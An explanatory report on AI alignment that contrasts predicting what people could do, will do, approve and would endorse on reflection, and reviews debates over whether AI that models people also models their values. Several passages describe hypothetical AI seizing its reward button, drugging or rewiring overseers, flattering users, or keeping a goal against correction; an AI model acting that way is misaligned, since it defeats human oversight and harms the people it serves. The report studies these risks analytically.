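# Is it easier to predict what people could do than what they would endorse?

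## What are the two prediction problems?

Many AI systems work by predicting people. A tutoring program estimates which problems a pupil can solve, a video feed estimates which clip a viewer will watch next, and companies train chatbots on estimates of which answers users will like. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in line with what people want, often ask how far skill at one such prediction carries over to another. The gap is widest between predicting ability and predicting considered endorsement. Ability prediction means estimating whether a person or group could succeed at a task under stated conditions. Predicting considered endorsement means estimating what a person would stand by after more information, time and reflection. Two other predictions often substitute for considered endorsement because they are easier to check: behaviour prediction,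 about what a person will do or choose, and approval prediction, about the rating a person will give when asked now.

### Four predictions about one evening

Suppose a woman is lying in bed at 11 pm, scrolling through short videos, with work the next day. She could stop, but she will carry on. She would give the next video a thumbs-up if the app asked, but over breakfast she would endorse stopping at eleven. All four statements can be true at once, and a forecaster who gets one right may be wrong about the others.

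Scoring a forecast requires a question precise enough to have an answer, and the observed answer (the ground truth) to compare the forecast with.

| Prediction | Question | What the forecaster must fix | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Could she put the phone down within a minute? | The hour, her tiredness, the phone's settings, any help she has, her reason to try | A trial under those conditions |
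| Behaviour | Will she still be scrolling at 11:10? | The moment, the app, what the feed offers | The phone's log |
| Approval | Would she give the next video a thumbs-up? | The video, the wording of the question, what she knows when she answers | Her rating |
| Considered endorsement | Would she endorse having stopped at eleven? | The length of the reflection, the information she gets, whose judgement counts | Her answer at the end of that process |

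Whether someone could do something depends on conditions that the word "could" mostly leaves unstated. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected 1,445 social media sessions, each followed by a short survey. In exit interviews, some participants described knowing that they had overrun and scrolling on anyway. They might not have been able to stop on an ordinary evening with no particular reason to, but they almost certainly could have for a hundred dollars. The phone's settings matter too. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field experiment with 280 people in which an app called One Sec added a short wait and an option to cancel before each launch of another app. Launches fell by 57% over six weeks. The experiment measured what people did rather than what they could do, and opening an app is different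 from leaving one, but the result suggests how much a small change in conditions can affect behavior. Failing to stop is also weak evidence of inability. Someone who scrolled until midnight may never have tried to stop, so a fair test of ability has to give people a reason to try.

Predictions about behaviour are easier to check because the phone records what people do, but their accuracy depends heavily on how demanding the question is. Half of the sessions that Ahmed and colleagues logged lasted 1.4 minutes or less, three quarters ended within 5.2 minutes, and the longest lasted 149 minutes. A forecaster who predicted that every session would end within six minutes would be right at least three quarters of the time without knowing anything about the users.

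Approval and considered endorsement are easy to confuse because both are verdicts. The survey in the same study asked users, just after they closed an app, how much they regretted the session on a scale from 1 to 7. Regret takes more thought than a thumbs-up because it involves a comparison with what one might have done instead. But the answer still counts here as an approval rating of the whole session, because the user has learned nothing new and has had little time to reflect.

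Even this quick verdict does not closely match behaviour. Regret correlated only weakly with the length of a session (0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more strongly (0.48) with how far users felt they had overrun their own intention. When Ahmed and colleagues put both into one statistical model, the link between regret and overrun barely weakened, while the link with length fell by half. Users also regretted sessions after midnight more than daytime sessions of equal length. An interviewee in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) reported much the same about watching videos and memes in the middle of the night. Neither study asked for a verdict the next morning, so the breakfast judgement in the example remains a plausible supposition.

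To predict what someone would endorse, we have to specify a process of reflection, just as we have to specify conditions to predict what they could do. The process might be a night's sleep, a week of keeping a sleep diary, or a long talk with a friend who loves the same videos. She might reach different answers through different processes, and philosophers dispute whether there is a single answer for her to find.

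Someone must also decide which of the woman's judgements counts, since she may judge differently at 11 pm and at breakfast. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user of an online platform as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a forward-looking "system 2". They treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. Many people would agree, but this is a choice about what to measure, and measurement can't settle it.

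### Four senses of "easier"

One prediction can be easier than another because forecasters come closer to the best possible score, because the ground truth takes fewer resources to collect, because the available data are enough to determine the answer, or because the prediction stays accurate when someone acts on it. A prediction can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another.

Raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparison, because people are inconsistent. If the woman would rate the same video differently on two evenings, no forecaster can match her every time. The best score any predictor can reach, given this inconsistency, is called the noise ceiling. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised with newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had them fill in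 surveys. They then gave this material to a language model, a program trained to predict text, and had it answer other survey questions as each participant would. It matched 72.8% of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the same survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The model's score divided by human consistency was 92%. This ratio overstates how well the model predicted, because always picking the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3%. The model covered about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and human consistency, which was 79.5%. A model that knew only each person's demographic details, such as age and gender, scored 60.4% and covered about a twentieth of the gap.

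Park and colleagues rightly call the 79.5% a benchmark rather than a ceiling, because the true ceiling on prediction accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with themselves. Suppose a person answers yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of that person's answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

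Disagreement between people further lowers the ceiling for any model that makes the same prediction for everybody. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how alike people judge faces to be, estimates upper and lower bounds on this kind of ceiling. It gets the upper bound by predicting each participant's ranking from the average of the whole group, and the lower bound by leaving that participant out of the average.

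For groups the ceiling can be much higher, because fluctuations in individuals' answers cancel out. Researchers often measure group predictions by rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranks survey questions by their average answer. For 44 questions that people answered in both 2025 and 2026, the two years' rankings correlated at 0.98. A language model's ranking of a different set of new questions correlated with people's at 0.71, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The model did better on questions about behaviour and experience (0.85) than on questions about attitudes. This hints that what people do may be easier to predict than what they think, but the evidence is slight because only nine questions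 were about behaviour and experience, and the answers were self-reported.

Ground truth about regret also takes more effort to collect than ground truth about behavior. In the scrolling study, software logged the start and end of each session in the background, but users had to answer a notification for every regret rating. Predictors learn from such answers, so the effort of collecting them affects how good the predictors can become. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to pick out the sessions that each user would regret more than usual, using only data available on the phone beforehand, such as the hour and the day's screen time. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen other one; random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.73 when its training data included some of the same person's other ratings. For people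 with no ratings in the training data, it scored 0.54, and adding smartwatch data hardly helped.

Considered endorsement takes even more work to measure, since someone has to give people information and time before asking them anything. If the reflection takes a year, the answer won't be available until then, and if it requires knowing every relevant fact, nobody will ever be able to collect the answer.

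Even plentiful data can also leave the answer open. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user consumes items one at a time. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*; once it has had enough, further items don't benefit it. Each item also appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, in which case the user automatically moves on to the next one. The session ends when system 2 has had enough and the latest item doesn't appeal to system 1. On average, system 2 therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items, and system 1 then extends the session by *p*/(1 − *p*) items.

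If Anna has *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, and Ben has *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, both consume 11 items per session on average. Their session lengths also have the same distribution, because *p* and *q* affect length symmetrically (provided that the items are good enough to bring both of them to the app). Yet Anna wanted ten of her 11 items and Ben wanted two. A platform could predict their session lengths as accurately as possible without knowing which of them is glad to have come. More data on session length would not help, but asking Anna and Ben a few questions might, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms add small amounts of other data.

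The last sense of "easier" concerns using a prediction to choose a system's actions. Suppose that the woman in bed has an even chance of liking each of 1,000 videos, and that an app estimates those chances with random errors of typically 0.1 either way. The estimates are right on average over the whole list. But the app will show her the video with the highest estimate, around 0.82, and her chance of liking it is still 0.5. The estimate is too high because choosing the top score favours videos that the app has overrated. Alignment researchers use the term overoptimisation for selecting so strongly on a predicted score that the chosen outputs score well because of errors in the prediction.

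Acting on a correct prediction can still do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host is right that the guest will eat more, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. In their model, changing a platform's content to raise engagement makes users happier in some cases and less happy in others, and it is hard to tell which from engagement alone. Engagement can even rise steadily until users abruptly quit.

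### Which prediction a system relies on

These distinctions matter because designers base their systems on different predictions and do not always say which. Social media feeds rely on behaviour. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes the assumption behind this, that what users do accurately reflects what they want.

Chatbot developers rely heavily on approval. They collect people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, train a reward model on them to score any output, and use the scores to train the chatbot or to select among its answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the usual version of this method to the economists' idea of revealed preference. It treats people as choosing the option they value more, with some random error. They object that people's errors are often systematic,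 and that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values.

Some developers now aim further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models that understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions run out. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it comes closest to considered endorsement. It warns against technology that serves people's short-term interest at long-term cost, and it treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn to write it. Even if Claude accurately predicts that this user could learn to write the code within a week, it still has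 to know what the user would want on reflection before it can decide whether to offer a lesson. The phrase "on reflection" leaves open how much reflection, and with what information.

A developer might hope that a system good enough at modelling what people can and will do can also model what they value. That hope rests on the competence argument, the inference from skill at modelling some aspect of people to skill at modelling their values.

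## Does understanding people imply understanding their values?

The competence argument has several steps, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones. In full, it has four premises:

1. Skill: a powerful AI system models people well in some respect.
2. Transfer: a system that models people well in that respect also models their values.
3. Access: people can find out what the system has modelled by asking it.
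4. Use: what people find out in this way can serve as the system's goal.

If all four hold, anyone who can build a powerful AI system can also have it pursue what people value.

Suppose the maker of a video app has the skill to predict, to the minute, when a woman watching in bed will put her phone down. Transfer would mean that the same program also contains an estimate of whether she would endorse having stopped at eleven. It might not contain one, since it has no data on how she feels the next morning. It might contain the estimate in a form that nobody can extract, in which case access fails. Or the company might extract the estimate and still choose videos that keep her watching.

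### An AI too confused to be dangerous

One form of the argument is a reply to stories about AI disasters. In a typical story, programmers tell a very powerful AI to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories contradict themselves. In an earlier essay, he argued that a machine that could not tell pleasing people from hooking them up to a drip would also misunderstand most other subtle things, including which way to point its weapon, and so would be too confused to be dangerous.

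Loosemore quotes a similar objection that Bill Hibbard made in 2006 to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the scenario, an AI learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces, and once it is powerful enough it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls these scenarios self-refuting for much the same reason. The AI in them is "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains and "so imbecilic" that it misunderstands a simple request.

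In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a possibility that these objections leave out, which is that the AI may understand what its programmers meant while nothing in its design makes it act on that understanding. Similarly, a con artist may know a widow's hopes better than her friends do and still cheat her. In the smiley story, one part of the AI scores outcomes and the rest works out how to bring about those with high scores. Even if the scoring part learned from a million pictures, the simplest rule that fits them all may well count a molecule-sized smiley as a smile if none of the pictures showed one. The smileys will then score highly even if the rest of the system knows everything about human happiness.

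Bensinger argues that programmers can't solve the problem simply by telling an AI to do what they mean. They have to set the goal in an early version of the AI, which he calls the seed, when neither they nor the seed understand human values in detail. The mature version will understand those values, but it will replace its goal only if doing so would serve the goal it already has. The programmers also can't ask the mature version how to build the seed, because it doesn't exist yet.

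Pinker's own essay supports Bensinger here. Pinker answers the fear that clever machines will want to dominate us by writing that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." That seems right, but if intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring a desire to do what the programmer meant either. Pinker adds that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals, and that engineers could hardly forget to install it. That ability helps only if human welfare is already among the system's goals.

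Loosemore's 2014 paper makes a different argument, which he thinks needs no assumptions about human values. A competent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short when time runs out. Yet when the programmers protest that the drip is a terrible mistake, the AI in the story treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore thinks an intelligent system could not tolerate this contradiction and would redesign itself to remove it.

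Loosemore also discusses "checking code", a safeguard Yudkowsky had considered, which compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky worried that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might find it more effective to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI would rewire them before asking, if its instructions are to ask first.

Loosemore's argument holds for an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers intended, because such an AI has a reason to treat their protest as evidence that it has gone wrong. An AI that simply aims for as many smiles as possible can admit that its reasoning is fallible and recheck its calculations, but it will still learn nothing from the protest about how to produce more smiles. Loosemore insisted that the original stories describe an AI that sincerely tries to make people happy. One of his critics answered that giving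 an AI that goal is the hard part.

The two sides also pictured different machines. Bensinger and Yudkowsky pictured one whose goal is written by programmers and stored separately from what the system learns. Loosemore expected goals and knowledge to develop together, spread across many interacting parts as they are in a brain. He pointed out that about seven billion people already had minds of this sort, while no intelligence of the other sort existed. Today's language models look more like his picture, since nobody writes their goals as a line of code. But what a model learns about people's wishes may still not determine what it does.

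### What Barnett claimed for GPT-4

For years, both sides could argue only about hypothetical AI systems, until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. This language model could give sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. Later that year, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that its success should make people at MIRI more optimistic about alignment. Readers have often thought he claimed more than he did.

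Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from reporting them legibly and from caring about them. A system reports them legibly if people can ask it about an outcome and learn how good or bad it is, and it cares about them if they guide what it does. A system could understand human values without reporting them legibly, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett claims that GPT-4 could report them legibly, with an accuracy approaching an average person's, at least for outcomes described in text. He also points out that it usually did what users intended rather than what they literally said. He says he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he doesn't think the problem of specifying them is completely solved.

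People at MIRI had never said that advanced AI would fail to understand people, as Barnett acknowledges. But he thinks they should still have been surprised, because they had portrayed it as very hard to specify what people want in a form that a machine could use. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room because his instruction left out everything else he cares about.

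In the best-known example, from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. He has a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome he can specify more likely but doesn't understand English. He sets it to favour outcomes in which his mother is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding conditions, but he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog, and many other things that he won't think of until the device has destroyed them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

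Barnett argues that we can now get something like a specification of that size by asking a language model. If a man had asked GPT-4 how to get his mother out of a burning building, it would not have told him to blow the building up, even though he never mentioned explosions. Barnett therefore asserts both transfer and access, with the judgement of an average person as the standard. He is also hopeful about use, because he expects it would be easier to get an AI to care about a function that reports human values than about the unwritten values themselves. Human values are complicated, but the function may be simple to point to.

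This partly answers Bensinger's point about the order of events. He expected the understanding to arrive in the mature system, when it would be too late to use it, but GPT-4 had a good deal of it while people could still retrain the model or switch it off. At least one defender of MIRI's position conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, though he denied that this solved a major part of the problem.

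GPT-4 is now several generations old. Its successors in 2026 work as agents, using tools and taking many steps between instructions. A user who asks an agent to free up space on a laptop won't list the family photographs it must keep, so the agent's actions now show how well it understands what people want, as its answers do. This makes Barnett's case for skill stronger than it was in 2023. The case for access gains less, because a more capable system is also better at telling people what they would like to hear, and its reports have to be checked against other evidence. Developers nevertheless rely on models' understanding of what people want, as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution both show.

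### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have trouble predicting what a person would give a thumbs-up. He thought the hard part was getting the right content into the system's preferences, which determine what it tries to bring about. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well include ball bearings if anyone could build one, but smoother bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will.

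In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same point. He writes that the story is about how complicated human values are, and that this bears on what people would have to get a superintelligence to want, not on what it could predict.

Predicting what people will approve of is a different problem from having goals they approve of. When a system expects a thumbs-up and gets a thumbs-down, the data contains the error, and a system that learns from data will tend to correct it. A goal that people dislike need not produce such an error, because the system can have that goal and still correctly predict every consequence of its actions, including how much people will object.

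Complexity in this argument means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Suppose the developers of an AI could do nothing to influence 20 of the bits that specify its values. Their chance of getting all 20 right by luck would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The more complicated human values are, the more bits there are to get right. One critic objected that this proves too much, because under such conditions even a fairly simple goal would almost never come out right. He added that developers don't rely on luck. In his view, they routinely train machines to compute very complicated functions, and any difficulty is in making the right function serve as the goal.

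Another participant in the debate gave a version of the worry that this objection does not answer. On this view, the worry depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a goal once the system already has a detailed model of the world. Suppose that human values take 30 bits and "whatever gets a high rating" takes 20, that both goals would do equally well in training, and that each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. The rating goal is then 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely as human values. A better model of the world might cut both figures by ten bits, because it has ready-made concepts for both, but the rating goal would still be about a thousand times as likely.

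These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely real training follows such a rule. But they illustrate how a system could become much better at modelling values without becoming more likely to pursue them.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics thought he had answered the wrong question. They said everyone agreed that a superintelligence would understand people, and the surprise was how much understanding had arrived long before superintelligence. Others challenged his distinction between predicting human preferences and having preferences, at least as he applied it to language models. They asked how anyone knows that a chatbot only predicts them. Developers can train a model to flatter users less, and unless someone can point to evidence about the model's internal workings, this looks like some evidence of control over whatever motivates it.

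One reader who sided with Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He thought that current models do care about people's preferences, in a sense, but that it is unclear whether they do so robustly. A robust concern for people would not compete with other goals, such as predicting text accurately. It would carry over to new situations without turning into a concern for approval, and it would persist when the system pursued its goals much harder and for much longer. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody could talk out of their guardrails, even without extra input or output filters. Asking whether a model's concern is robust seems better than asking whether it "really" cares, because people can test robustness.

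Yudkowsky also objects to using a model's answers as a goal because the function that scores outcomes has to exist somewhere physically, whether as a program on a server or a person pressing a button. A system optimizing for a high score may be able to raise it faster by drugging the person or seizing the button than by doing anything useful. But Barnett argues that judging an output is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use other AI tools, ones that don't pursue goals of their own, to help. His answer depends on the quality of that supervision, and supervisors who can detect that a system has seized the button may still give high marks to work that only looks good.

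### Phoning a friend

According to a summary that Barnett accepted, his position is that people can now point an AI at roughly human values with a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. An opponent replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Billions of people can already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, but nobody thinks that being able to phone them, or a moral philosopher, solves the alignment problem. The opponent argued that Barnett would need a specific way of using GPT-4 that phoning a friend doesn't offer in order to count it as a major advance.

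Barnett's defenders answered that the system could draw on the language model's knowledge as it reasons, because the model is part of the system. The model already has the relevant facts and can examine a plan as the system develops it, using the same picture of the world that produced the plan. A stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision, could not take in all the facts if told them, and would delay every step to think it over. One defender compared using the model to consulting someone as clever as you are who is plugged into your brain.

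I think the analogy with the phone partly fails for this reason. The built-in adviser is faster and better informed than the stranger, but its advice still has no effect unless the system acts on it. Putting the adviser inside the system also creates a new weakness, because the adviser shares any mistaken beliefs the system has about the world, whereas a stranger might at least question them.

Another of MIRI's defenders questioned the quality of the advice, arguing that pointing a superintelligence at what a model of a careful person would conclude is different from pointing it at what the person would conclude, because small flaws in the model can add up over a long chain of reflection. If a model reproduced each step of someone's thinking with probability 0.99, and no later step repaired a mistake, it would get through 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time. Errors may matter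 less in real reflection, since people often reach the same conclusion by different routes, but a model's accuracy on quick questions is still weak evidence that it would be accurate on questions that take long reflection.

### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader who worked through the whole exchange concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most commenters on his argument meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers meant what people would arrive at through idealised reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

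The difference greatly affects what we can conclude from GPT-4. Anyone could learn people's values in the everyday sense by asking GPT-4 or a passer-by. To work out what idealised reflection would yield, a system would have to deliberate, come up with moral considerations nobody has thought of yet, and judge them well. The reader thought this was about as difficult as making scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4. He also doubted that the idealised sense was coherent, and whether reflection has a single endpoint is a separate question.

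An argument Yudkowsky made in 2008 supports this diagnosis. He wrote that no set of training examples can fully define a category like "good", because the future will contain borderline cases that nobody has imagined and that people would have to argue about before they knew what to say. Learning today's answers does not by itself teach a model how those arguments would end.

One of MIRI's defenders suggested training a model only on text written up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should aim for, and seeing whether it comes up with something like idealised reflection by itself. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly, but it would help to distinguish original moral thinking from repetition.

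Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky's full ambition requires values in the idealised sense, but noted that Yudkowsky had also recommended starting with AI systems that carry out limited tasks. A system tasked with curing cancer needs to know that it must not kill the patients, and it can learn that from almost anyone. Yudkowsky has also said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means that even building a powerful AI that doesn't kill everybody is difficult. By that standard, everyday values might be good enough.

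The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's side of the argument, that stronger systems need more exact goals, pulls the other way.

A small error in a system's goal does little harm when the system makes modest changes, but a system that searches through far more options is more likely to find one where the error is large.

In this report's terms, the everyday sense of "human values" covers behaviour prediction and approval prediction (Yudkowsky's example of an easy prediction, a thumbs-up, is approval), and the idealised sense is considered endorsement in its most demanding form. Most of what people mean by thinking something over lies between these two senses. Neither side said much about these intermediate cases, although researchers can collect people's answers in them and compare those answers with predictions.

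### The step from skill to values

The participants disagree most openly about use, as the table shows.

| Author | Transfer | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Asserts it in his earlier essay; claims not to need it in 2014 | Relies on programmers telling the AI what they meant | Asserts that a competent AI would correct its goal |
| Pinker | Asserts it for the AI in the disaster stories | Does not discuss it | Takes it for granted |
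| Bensinger | Accepts it for a superintelligence, doubts it for the seed | Thinks the answers would come too late | Denies that it follows from understanding |
| Barnett | Asserts it, to the standard of an average person | Asserts it for GPT-4 | Thinks access makes it easier; does not claim that GPT-4 cares |
| Yudkowsky | Accepts it for a superintelligence | Thinks that even a perfect source of answers would not be enough | Denies that anyone knows how to achieve it |

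Transfer gets much less scrutiny, partly because the examples make it look safe. Almost everyone would reject a dopamine drip or an exploding building, whether they answered immediately or after a year's thought. A system that predicts approval well will therefore get these cases right even if it can't predict considered endorsement. The woman with her phone is a better test because her immediate judgment differs from her considered one.

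A system that learns to predict human writing is likely to learn a good deal about what people want, because treating people as having beliefs and desires may be an efficient way to predict what they will say, as Bensinger grants. Pinker's argument against the disaster stories depends on this kind of transfer, but he gives a reason to doubt it in the same essay. He describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with its own knowledge of a particular kind of problem. If he is right, an AI could be very good at rewiring brains but poor at judging whether anyone would want it to.

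Bensinger's doubts about the seed support the same conclusion. He argues that programming and working out what humanity would want on reflection are different skills, and that humans have the first but not the second. He also suggests why a machine might develop them at different speeds. Its builders can easily reward it for reasoning better, because they can check its answers against the world, but they would struggle to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to moral dilemmas, because they don't know the answers themselves.

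Whether understanding people transfers to understanding their values depends on which skill a system starts with and which values it needs to model. A system that can predict thumbs-ups needs little more to predict everyday moral judgements, which GPT-4 could largely do by 2023. It is much harder to get from what people could do to what they would endorse on reflection. Knowing that the woman could put her phone down for a hundred dollars does little to help predict what she would stand by at breakfast. Behaviour looks like a more promising starting point, since people's choices often reflect what they value. But even if a system correctly predicted every choice a person will ever make, those choices might fit more than one account of the person's values.

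## Would a perfect model of behaviour reveal what people value?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a simplified version of this question. Suppose we have a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with no limits on speed or memory. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because in practice we have only a small part of the table and computers with limited speed and memory. He considered even the easy version far from solved.

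For the woman scrolling in bed, the table would include much more than the phone's log. It would list what she would do at 11:10 if her battery died, if a friend rang, or if someone offered her a hundred dollars to stop. We could use it to predict everything she would do, but it would not list what she wants.

### Why more accuracy leads only to imitation

The standard method for inferring what people want from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Economists independently developed very similar mathematics to estimate what consumers want, as Rawat and Rust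 (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Any such method needs a rule that connects wants to actions. The simplest rule is that people always choose what is best for them. A more common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. If carrying on is worth 1 more to the woman than stopping, she will carry on about 88% of the time when *β* is 2 and half the time when *β* is 0.

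This rule treats all mistakes as random. If she scrolls past midnight five nights a week, the method implies that she values the videos more than the sleep, because random mistakes would not favour the videos so consistently.

Making the model more accurate wouldn't fix this. A model that predicts her every tap can only reproduce what she would do, including scrolling until midnight. To help her do better, an assistant has to depart from her behaviour only where she is making a mistake, which requires a model of her errors. Christiano concludes that modelling human error is the main part of the problem, and he doubts that it would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning doesn't supply a model of error either, because it improves a model by comparing predictions with observations, and the observations don't show which actions were mistakes.

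In narrow domains a crude model of error is often good enough, as Christiano accepts. The largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust also describe economists who estimated what Danish car buyers want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The economists then calculated how buyers would respond to taxes that Denmark had never tried, which a model that only imitated past purchases could not have done.

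Drivers mostly know where they are going, and a wrong turn is easy to recognise as a mistake. Christiano's examples of harder tasks are designing a city, running a company and setting good policies. Such decisions have consequences that the people making them can't foresee, and others dispute for decades which decisions were mistakes.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised Christiano's worry as a theorem. They describe a person using a reward function *R*, which contains everything she wants, and a planner *p*, which contains how she turns wants into actions, including her biases, forgetfulness and skill. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour, *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer knows *π* perfectly and has to work out *p* and *R*.

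For any behaviour and any reward function, some possible planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. Knowing exactly what someone does therefore doesn't rule out anything she might want.

Several quite different pairs fit the woman who scrolls until midnight:

| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | What a helper would do if it took these wants as its goal |
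|---|---|---|
| To be rested, and to enjoy some videos | Sensibly by day, impulsively late at night | Help her stop at eleven |
| To do exactly what she does | Always picks the action she wants most | Leave everything as it is |
| To do anything except what she does | Always picks the action she wants least | Prevent whatever she is about to do |
| Nothing | Goes through the same motions whatever she wants | Anything at all |
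| To be exhausted, and to miss the videos | Acts as the woman in the first row would if she wanted the opposite | Keep her awake all night, without videos |

Negating both the planner and the reward in the first pair gives the last pair. Mindermann and Armstrong define −*p* as the planner that gives the same result for any reward as *p* gives for the negative of that reward, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. Negating both the planner and the reward in the second row gives the third.

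An AI that acts on the wrong pair could do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Every reward function fits the behaviour, so the AI can't rule that one out.

Specialists already knew of a milder ambiguity. Suppose we add five points to the reward for arriving at a certain café and subtract five for leaving it. Anyone who passes through ends up with the same total (ignoring any preference for getting points early), so the change doesn't affect behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited data can't rule out changes of this kind. They are usually harmless, because rewards that differ only in this way, or in scale, rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, as Skalse and Abate note in *Quantifying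 the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and has the right planner will therefore recover the right ranking. But the observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem doesn't know the planner, and watching the person in more situations need not help.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Many theories fit any set of facts, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether choosing the simplest pair would also yield the sensible one. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest pair is the one that takes the shortest program to produce.

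Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair that fits her behaviour can be turned into a program that reproduces it by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The pair in which she wants nothing is only slightly longer than that, since it consists of the million-bit program and a note that the reward is always zero. The pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does is almost as short.

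Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the sensible pair is longer because it has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a buyer must specify how much of each price reflects taste and how much the irrelevant number. It must also include one explanation of behaviour where people disagree, as American and Indian participants systematically did in another study. If all this took only 100 extra bits, and each bit halved a theory's probability, the sensible pair would be about 10³⁰ times less probable than the one in which she wants nothing.

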